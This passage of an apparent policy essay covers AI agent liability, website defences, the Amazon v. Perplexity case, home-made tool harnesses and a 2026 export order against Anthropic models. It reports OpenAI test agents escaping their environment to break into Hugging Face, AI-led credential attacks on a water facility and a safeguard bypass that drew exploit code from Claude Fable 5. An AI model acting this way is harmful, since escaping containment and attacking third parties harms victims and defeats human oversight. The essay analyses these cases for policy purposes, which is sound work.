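The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers who commit, conspire to commit or attempt a hacking offence, so they could act after a failed attack, before anyone has lost money. Victims would presumably rely on the CFAA's existing right to sue. Murphy says that the heads of big AI companies could go to prison. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that lawyers and researchers at a congressional panel in October were more cautious, and warned against assuming that a developer had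 criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

The bill would extend the CFAA, which covers people who break into computers, to companies that carelessly build or run systems that do so. Congress has not passed it, so it faces the same January deadline as Warner's bills. A separate House proposal, the CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

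### A known company and an unknown user

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the bill because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. OpenAI knew the agents might be able to hack, because it was testing that ability. The argument in court would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. According to Mondaq, the test environment had one link to the outside, through another company's software, and the models found a flaw in that software on 9 July. A court might accept a single guarded link as reasonable for an ordinary model, but it would be harder to justify for a hacking test with some safeguards turned off.

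OpenAI can also pay, and two lawsuits already under way against it do not depend on the new bill. Dickinson Wright describes both. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, is suing under California's computer-access law. Florida's attorney general is also suing, and has named Sam Altman personally. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. That remedy would work much like a licence, so relying on lawsuits does not necessarily avoid restrictions.

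A company can shift some of this risk by contract. The same law firm reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term determines whether the provider or its customer pays, but it doesn't bind third parties who never signed it, such as a hospital whose network the agent broke into.

Suppose instead that somebody downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack the same hospital. The operator is plainly liable, but the hospital cannot tell from its request logs who that is. Its lawyers might turn to the developer, who would say that the model had reasonable safeguards at release. The lawyers would answer that everyone knows users can remove them. If a court agreed with the hospital, publishing the weights of any model that can hack would become very risky for an American company, and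 a liability law would have restricted open weights after all. If it agreed with the developer, the hospital would get nothing. Keith reports that the October panel also expected liability to be harder to establish when several parties have modified an open model.

Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing $50 million of damage, and a $2 million precaution would remove the risk. The precaution is worth taking, because it prevents an expected loss of $5 million. But each operator compares the $2 million with what it expects to pay in compensation, which depends on how likely it is to be found and how much it owns.

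| Operator | Chance that the victim identifies it | Most it can pay | Expected payment without the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 90% | $50 million | $4.5 million |
| Start-up | 90% | $10 million | $0.9 million |
| Anonymous user | 5% | $50,000 | $250 |

Only the large company saves money by taking the precaution. Compulsory insurance could change the start-up's decision, because an insurer covering the full $50 million would charge much more if the start-up skipped the precaution. The October panel discussed such a scheme, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance for nuclear accidents in the United States. Insurance would not change the anonymous user's behaviour, because that user would not buy it.

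Liability could also make companies less willing to disclose incidents. OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties about what its agents did, and some of them might otherwise never have known. Senator Ruben Gallego pointed out at the September hearing that AI companies have no general duty to report rogue models. Without that duty, a tougher liability law gives companies a reason to keep quiet, so it should come with a reporting requirement.

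### Defences at the point of action

A bank, shop or water company can enforce limits on an agent without knowing which model is behind its requests. The most familiar limit is a login, which keeps an agent without the password out of the account. A site can also ask for a second proof, such as a code sent to a phone, before it allows anything important.

A rate limit caps how often a visitor may try something. At the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, described a case in which an AI model led attackers into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 credential attacks, which use guessed or stolen login details. If a site allows each visitor five wrong passwords an hour, 2,800 attempts take 560 hours, or more than three weeks. If 700 agents looked like separate visitors, they could make the same number of attempts in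 less than an hour. The site therefore has to count failures for each account as well as for each visitor.

Spending limits work in a similar way. If Ana gives a shopping agent a card that her bank caps at £50 a week, the agent can waste at most £50 a week, however badly the harness or the model behaves. But the agent also can't buy her a £90 train ticket without asking.

Many sites also try to block automated visitors by setting a puzzle or watching for behaviour that looks mechanical. This sometimes shuts out people, and it treats Ana's harmless assistant like a thief's. To admit one and refuse the other, a site needs to know whose agent is making the request. Programs have long identified themselves with a "user-agent string", a short label they send with each request. But a program writes its own label, so it can leave it out or copy another program's.

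A signed identity is harder to fake. The company behind an agent signs each request with a secret number called a private key. The website checks the signature against a matching public key, which anyone may have. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, so the site learns which company vouches for the agent. The company can also state in the signed message which user authorised the agent, for what and until when. A bank could then check for itself the agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024.

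Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act points in this direction. A summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says agents would have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation, and that NIST would identify technical standards for authentication. (The Stop Rogue AI Act is concerned with agents on an organisation's own network instead.)

A signature identifies a company but does not prove that its agent is safe. OpenAI could have signed for all its agents in July, and Hugging Face would then have known at once whom to call. But an agent that has escaped its test environment may well send requests without a signature. A site can treat unsigned visitors more warily, for example by letting them read pages but not log in. That would also affect people who run open-weight models at home and people who have good reasons not to identify themselves.

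### Amazon v. Perplexity

A site that recognises an agent may still have trouble keeping it out. The main legal test so far is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on what to do next. The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, then communicates with Amazon.

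Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's equivalent law.

In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. She did not treat a customer's consent as a substitute for Amazon's, and Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

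The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges decided that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not rule on Amazon's permission. The assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an agent. They limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

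Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence about its own servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). That evidence could matter a great deal, since the August ruling depended on which machines contacted Amazon's. On 1 December the trial court dismissed part of the amended case but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

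A website can still block an agent by technical means, as Amazon has since done to keep Muse, Meta's assistant, out of its store. But for now Amazon has no court order under the hacking laws against a company whose agent works through the customer's own browser. The judges noted that Amazon could enforce its terms of service against its customers, but few shops want to sue their customers. The result might differ for Ana's travel app, because the app company's own machines contact the timetable service.

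Supporters of open access mostly sided with Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief for Perplexity together with Mozilla and EleutherAI, which publishes open models. But people who want websites to handle defence must also let them turn visitors away. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, says site operators need that power against hostile attacks, but he expects them to claim more of it than necessary.

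Warner's bill is meant to let platforms block AI agents for security reasons but not out of commercial self-interest. It would apply to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). Under the June draft, such a platform could block a user's agent only if the agent was unregistered or repeatedly enabled malicious activity, or if the user withdrew consent (FindKnowDo, *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*). Amazon could not, for example, block Comet to protect its own shopping assistant if Comet was registered. But the word "repeatedly" is worrying for banks, which would want to block an agent the first time it helped a thief.

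### Late payment and weak targets

Liability compensates victims only after the harm, but supporters argue that the prospect of paying damages changes behaviour beforehand, and the large company in the invented example does take the precaution. This works only where victims can detect the harm and trace it. When Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems during tests, two of the organisations did not notice until Anthropic told them. *Law-Following AI*, a legal article that proposes designing agents to obey the law, argues that an agent serving only its owner's interests would have some reason to avoid wrongs that are easy to detect and attribute, but would commit others when they benefited its owner. The article accepts that liability is useful but considers it a weak safeguard in some settings, such as government work, where legal immunities often block lawsuits.

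Some harms are also too large for any company to pay for. In a pandemic, the dead could not be compensated at all, and insurance would pay only up to the limit of the policy. Supporters of open access can argue that society should instead guard the step at which information is turned into a weapon, for example by requiring laboratories that print DNA to screen every order. That is a good answer where there are few suppliers and all of them comply, but it still restricts access, at laboratories instead of models. The case for leaving the strongest models open is weakest for harms on this scale.

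Finally, many targets are poorly defended. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks, so some of these systems may be getting harder to protect. They need protection anyway, because human criminals already attack hospitals and water companies, and better logins work against criminals as well as agents. That justifies spending on defence whatever happens to models, but not releasing a model before the spending has had any effect.

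The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience, according to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. ITPro asked more than 50 experts what the term means, and they did not agree. Backup specialists talked about restoring systems after an agent deletes something, while security teams talked about treating each agent as a new kind of identity. A funder could pay for either without helping a small water company that has an old control network and nobody to replace it.

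## Whether tools can be withheld from a model that people can already use

Supporters of tool limits usually assume that a model has only the tools its provider grants, so a model offered without an email tool cannot send email. Critics answer that the provider has only declined to supply the tool itself, and that anyone who can write or download a short program can add it. Which side is right depends largely on who runs the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls. The provider of a finished app runs the harness for its users, but a customer who uses the API runs their own.

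### A home-made calculator

Suppose a provider removes tool use from its API, so that the model accepts and returns only text and has no special format for tool calls. Ana wants help with some survey results and knows that language models sometimes get arithmetic wrong, so she tells the model in her request to put any calculation on its own line, beginning with the word CALCULATE, and then stop. To work out what share of 1,400 people passed a test that 400 passed, the model writes "CALCULATE 400 / 1400". A short program on Ana's laptop looks for lines that begin with that word, does the division and sends the whole text back to the model with 0.29 added at the end. The model then writes that 29 per cent passed.

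The provider received two ordinary requests, and Ana's laptop did the division. To prevent this, the provider would have to stop the model from writing a line of text in a format the user chose, and people want that ability for spreadsheets, forms and computer programs. If Ana's program looked up train times instead of dividing numbers, the provider would still see only text.

OpenAI added an official tool interface to its API on 13 June 2023, and its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) explained that such an interface makes this exchange more reliable. The customer's software still runs the tools.

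Ana can still connect the model only to tools she can access, so a bank or a chemical supplier can withhold its service, which the model's provider cannot do.

### What the provider can still do

A provider that cannot block home-made tools can still watch for them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) suggest in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that developers analyse what customers send to a model and what comes back, then restrict features or limit how often a risky customer may use it. A home-made harness leaves some traces. Its requests tend to arrive in quick succession, each repeating the last with a little text added at the end, and the model's answers repeatedly use the same format. The text also shows what the commands are for, so a provider that sees a model working through a stranger's mail server can close the account, whatever software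 the customer is running.

Most harmless business software, including Ana's travel app, produces the same traces. A provider that closed every account with this pattern would lose many of its best customers, so it has to judge the content of the requests, partly by using safety classifiers to screen them.

Limits on frequency are simpler. If an account may send 20 requests an hour, a task that needs 200 rounds takes ten hours, while somebody who is only chatting may never notice the limit. Such limits lose some of their effect when the model can write programs. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday product tasks, found that a single block of code could replace a long series of tool calls, often with better results. A limit on requests does much less to slow an agent that needs only three rounds for a task that used to take thirty.

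None of these measures work for open-weight models, because there is no traffic to monitor or account to close. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a harness for small open-weight models on an ordinary Windows computer, where the model, the harness and the tools can all belong to the same person.

### How home-made tools spread

Programmers began giving models tools before AI companies supplied them. In October 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described a way to connect PaLM, a Google language model, to Wikipedia without changing its weights. The model was given a handful of worked examples in which written reasoning alternated with three commands: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. Outside software ran each command and added the result to the text. The method was easy to copy, but the early gains were modest. On a test of checking factual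 claims, accuracy rose to 60.9 per cent, from 56.3 per cent when the same model reasoned step by step without Wikipedia. On questions that combined facts from several pages, accuracy was slightly lower with Wikipedia, at 27.4 per cent against 29.4.

LangChain, a free package of ready-made parts for connecting models to documents and tools, first came out on 24 October 2022. By April 2023 it offered more than 15 tools and had over 350 contributors, according to LangChain's *Announcing our $10M seed round led by Benchmark* (2023).

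In February 2023, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta showed in *Toolformer* that a model could also learn to use tools through training. They started with GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6.7 billion parameters, and had it insert possible tool calls into ordinary text. They ran each call and kept it only if its result improved the model's prediction of the following words by more than a set amount. They then trained the model on the remaining calls. The tools included a calculator, a calendar and a search engine.

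On 17 March the programmer Simon Willison published his own version of ReAct, with a calculator and a Wikipedia search. He reported in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs* (Willison, 2023) that adding these abilities took "a few dozen lines of Python". He also repeated the technology writer Matt Webb's observation that running a model in a loop had become far cheaper because OpenAI had recently cut the price of its chat model to a tenth.

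Six days later, OpenAI announced its plug-ins for people on a waiting list and acknowledged that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. AutoGPT appeared while most users were still waiting. It prompted GPT-4 to divide a goal into smaller tasks, put them in order and carry them out, with access to the internet. Changelog Nightly (2023), a newsletter that tracks projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, listed it with 2,104 stars (users' public bookmarks) on 2 April. Ten days later it had 35,559, including 6,870 added in a single day, and LangChain had 25,063. Yan and colleagues record that paying ChatGPT subscribers in general got plug-ins only in May. The official tool interface for the API followed in June. Willison described it as in effect a version of ReAct, which was by then eight months old.

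OpenAI's gradual release therefore did little to delay programmers, though it delayed everybody else. The figures for AutoGPT reflect curiosity more than successful use. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which four agents built on language models could generally find a password in a set of files, but none managed to set up a Bitcoin wallet. Home-made agents were fairly harmless in 2023 because the models were weak, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 show that nobody can count on that any more.

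### Compute-equivalent gain

It would hardly matter who could attach tools to a model if the tools added very little. Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how much they add. Tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge use different scales, so the researchers converted every improvement into a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the amount of extra training that would produce the same result.

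The calculation starts with a model trained with an amount of computing power C. Researchers measure its score on a test, add a tool and measure again. They then estimate C′, the computing power that would have been needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the tool:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Toolformer, for example, is a version of GPT-J trained to use tools. With them, it beat GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, and training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, or about 20 times as many. On these tests, the gain from tools was therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. Teaching GPT-J to use the tools took only about 0.1 per cent as much computation as its original training.

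The researchers applied this method to published results for tools, prompting methods, agent software and other techniques that people apply after training.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: calculator, search and other tools | More than 20 on some tests, none on translation | About 0.1% |
| WebGPT: a web browser | More than 13 on one test | About 0.01% |
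| Retrieval: looking up similar text | More than 43 on one test, much less on others | Less than 3.3% |
| LATS: an agent that tries several approaches | More than 10 on one programming test | None, but about 80 times the running cost |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, meaning they improved a model as much as a training run more than five times the size would. This is a problem for anyone who relies on limits to computing power, because a rule that covers only large training runs would miss these cheap additions.

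The numbers are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and some of the models they compared differed in more than size. The ratio is also meaningless when extra training does not help. Schick and colleagues asked their models questions about dates, such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago. GPT-J answered 3.9 per cent correctly and the far larger GPT-3 only 0.8 per cent, while Toolformer, which had a calendar, reached 27.3 per cent. Training on old text cannot give a model today's date, so the calendar's benefit cannot be expressed as an amount of extra training.

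The estimates describe models from 2023 and earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but the practical advice has lasted better. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test a model with the best tools available and apply protections before it reaches a dangerous level, because somebody may improve it after release. A developer that offers a model through an API should therefore assume that customers will add any tool they can get, and should not call the model safe merely because it comes without a particular tool.

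### Recent measurements

Newer studies compare the same model under different conditions, so their results don't have to be converted into computing power. *JFinBench* (2026) tested 12 models on questions from Japanese financial certification exams, first without tools and then with a terminal and web access. Every model improved, one of them by 29.9 points, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one shrank from 12.4 points to 4.4. The same three models still led in both settings, and models that knew more on their own generally did better with tools too.

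That pattern supports the argument for controlling access to the strongest models, since good tools often don't make a weak model strong. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) provides further support. Tools for finding the relevant part of a program helped small models more than large ones, but a model with 4 billion weights and these tools did not match a model with 32 billion weights without them.

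For some tasks, models depend almost entirely on running code. In an experiment in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two models had solved one step of a hard reasoning problem by writing and running a program. The researchers left the successful program in the conversation but told the models that they could not run anything more. Accuracy fell to less than half a per cent, even when the models could check and revise their work. A provider that could prevent execution would therefore remove most of a model's ability on such tasks. But it would also have to stop the model from writing the program, because users could run it on any laptop.

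The quality of the harness matters too. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three models of similar strength the same 100 programming tasks in three harnesses. The minimal harness could not retry a failed tool call or check the work. The improved one retried failures and kept the model's input short, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

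| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by at most 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable models. Even the minimal harness, shown in the first column, got between 80 and 87 per cent of the full harness's score. This matters for the dispute over tool limits because it suggests that an amateur's simple loop may be good enough for many purposes.

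Other studies found smaller differences. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on AI research tasks, each model's best result varied by no more than 0.035 across three harnesses. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the harness had a modest effect on the quality of investment banking work but a large one on how long it took. Competent developers had built all of these harnesses, which may be why they performed alike. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that a minimal harness with well-chosen parts can do nearly as well as an elaborate one. Both findings weaken the case for withholding tools because they suggest that a user does not need an elaborate harness.

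Adding tools badly can make a model perform worse. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) reports that most of the leading models tested scored lower in a basic agent for designing computer chips than they did without it. Zhang and colleagues cite a software company that raised its agent's success rate from 80 to 100 per cent by cutting its tools from 15 to two. An amateur could easily make the same mistake of giving a model too many tools.

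*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much worse a model performs without the official interface. Three models attempted the same 15 customer service tasks for a shop, once through the official tool-calling format and once through a ReAct loop, in which the model writes its commands as ordinary text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11 tasks with the official format and eight with the loop. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from ten to seven, and GPT-4o from ten to six. Chance alone could move a result by about two tasks, so the exact differences mean little. If the general pattern is right, a customer who lost the official interface could still run an agent, but it would be noticeably less reliable.

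### What the friction is worth

Defenders of tool limits can accept most of this and still want the limits. Building a harness takes skill, time and patience with failures, and most people never try. Yan and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at more than 180 million in June 2024. AutoGPT had 187,900 stars on 1 November 2026, according to Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*, about one for every thousand of those ChatGPT users. Stars are a poor measure of how many people run a program, and AutoGPT is only one of many, but the difference in scale is probably real. Most people use the product as the company supplies it, so the company's choice of tools determines what their agents can do.

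This matters most for accidents, because Ana doesn't want her assistant to buy the wrong ticket and so has no reason to build a payment tool for that purpose. Limits also discourage casual misuse, since someone who would send a thousand abusive emails with one click may not spend a weekend writing software to do it.

The effort needed is falling, though. Only the first person has to build a harness, and everyone after that can download it, as thousands of people could with AutoGPT within days. Models can also write and improve the software. In one experiment in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), an automated process revised the harness around a small Claude model and doubled the share of new programming tasks the model solved, from 11.1 to 22.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues cite another automated system that raised GPT-5.4's score on a test of terminal tasks from 69.7 to 77 per cent. Money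 may be a more lasting obstacle than skill, but it would discourage a prankster more than a criminal gang. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compared 66 combinations of model and harness, found that the same model could cost several times more to run in one harness than in another.

The value of the friction also depends on who does the harm. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse an email tool if it came with the product, and withholding it makes 950 of them give up. If all 1,000 would have done equal damage, the limit prevents 95 per cent of it. If each of the 50 who persist does 100 times as much damage as each of the others would have, the limit prevents only about 16 per cent. The first case resembles spam and the second resembles serious hacking, so the same restriction can be well worth having against spam but do little to prevent serious hacking.

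Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many real users give up when a tool is missing. The studies above compare harnesses, and the experts who ran them wanted the harnesses to work. A provider could find out by withholding a new tool from a random selection of API customers for a few months, then counting how many of them built a replacement and comparing confirmed abuse in the two groups. Gradual releases like that of the 2023 plug-ins allow a similar comparison, although people on a waiting list are keener than average and might misuse a tool more or less often than others.

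Researchers outside the companies could time volunteers as they try to connect a harmless tool, such as a calculator or a weather service, to a model that lacks one. The volunteers would include programmers and non-programmers, and half of each group would have an AI coding assistant. If non-programmers succeed within an hour with the assistant's help, lack of programming skill is no longer much of a barrier.

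Neither test would show how much damage the persistent users do. To measure that, incident reports would have to record whether an agent was using tools supplied by the provider, a downloaded harness, or one its operator had written. Withholding the provider's tools is worth the inconvenience to other users if most serious incidents involve those tools. If most involve harnesses the provider never saw, protecting the services those agents attack would do more good.

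## Whether providers can tell who is using their models

A provider cannot stop its customers from adding tools, but it can refuse to serve particular people if it knows who they are. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to refuse service to every foreign national worldwide. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off its two strongest models for everyone.

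### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to say its researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and at least five other companies also called. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

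The US government's written order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. and took effect at once. It suspended access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but did not affect the company's other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the models when it lost access.

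*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, which restored access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The government's first workable version of the order thus dropped nationality as the test and relied on vetting organisations. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

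### What Amazon found

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable did not keep this particular ability from them, since anyone could download Kimi.

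Some officials described a much more serious failure, in which the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had only asked questions that ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. The available evidence therefore favours Anthropic on the technical point, though much of it comes through Anthropic.

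### The government's reasons

US officials had been losing patience with Anthropic for weeks, and two of them gave their account in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos. The company later disclosed that roughly 50 more already had access, and the two officials say it took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted to use export controls, but others in the administration thought that was too drastic.

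Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, also reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which may be the same case. Lutnick's formal reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The South Korean outlet Digital Today reports that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings before the order and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export control agency BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) quotes him saying that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

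Sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of the President's June executive order on frontier models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". On Friday morning the administration asked for technical experts to come to Washington, and they arrived on Sunday night.

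People close to Anthropic dispute most of this. They say the company told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, never refused to fix anything, and did not withhold a partner's name. It cut off the South Korean firm quickly, and its staff met officials by video all weekend. A spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in the conversations about Fable's safeguards. The executive order gave officials 60 days to create a testing process, and only ten days had passed.

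The government's best argument concerns the partner list. If a provider tells officials that a dangerous model will go to 111 named organisations and then gives it to about 50 others, officials have good reason to ask who else has it. But that was a problem with Mythos, and an order limited to Mythos would have dealt with it. Fable's safeguards were a separate matter, and Americans can misuse weak safeguards as easily as foreigners can. A ban on foreign nationals fits only the worry about foreign intelligence services, whose staff would be unlikely to reveal their nationality when signing up. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, the ban led to the shutdown that officials had asked for that afternoon.

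### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained its stricter classifier to block Amazon's technique and also made three commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), citing Lutnick's letter of 30 June, says the company committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Anthropic offered officials early access to its models and their safeguards, with staff to help test both.

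Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft scores how much a bypass lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, the two sides might have avoided a day of arguing over whether the word "jailbreak" applied.

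None of the announced changes gave Anthropic a way to check users' nationality. If Lutnick repeated the order, the company might well have to cut off all users again.

### Whether a question to a model is an export

American export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country. It also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which is how the order could apply to Anthropic's own engineers.

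Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence because an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter.

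In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. If a programmer in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5 running on a computer in Virginia, for example, the weights stay in Virginia and only the answer crosses the border. The opinions are still on the BIS website, and cloud companies have relied on them for years. Their distinction is much like Shevlane's between letting people use a tool and giving them the information inside it.

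The government could reply that the model's answer is itself the export. If a model writes working attack code for a customer abroad, the customer has received something that the law might well control if an engineer had emailed it. Mondaq's analysis suggests a similar, narrow reading of the order, in which BIS was concerned with what these models can produce and was not claiming power over AI models in general. But that reasoning supports control only over dangerous answers, and the order covered all answers, including harmless ones such as train times.

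It is also unclear what the controlled technology was. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and Lutnick did not identify what Fable and Mythos were necessary for. The Biden administration's abandoned rule was clearer on this point because it applied to model weights, which are files that someone can send abroad. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians and Japanese. Mondaq's analysis accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its fears, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

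Critics cite a bill in Congress as further evidence that BIS lacked the power, because BIS would not need a new law if it already had it. The House passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that it would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as it regulates exports. The critics' inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* covers even negligent access, which would probably push providers to check their customers more closely. It would not settle whether a model is a controlled item.

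The Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not list the Act among them. The Act will lapse in January unless the Senate acts. BIS has taken a similarly broad view of its powers over rented chips.

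Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned how the department had made the decision. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked Lutnick whether he had carried out the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology, and whether open-weight models had the same abilities. Kessler told the House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications get. That may be true of the regulation, but it does not settle whether the department met the Act's requirements.

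### Legion LegalTech v. United States

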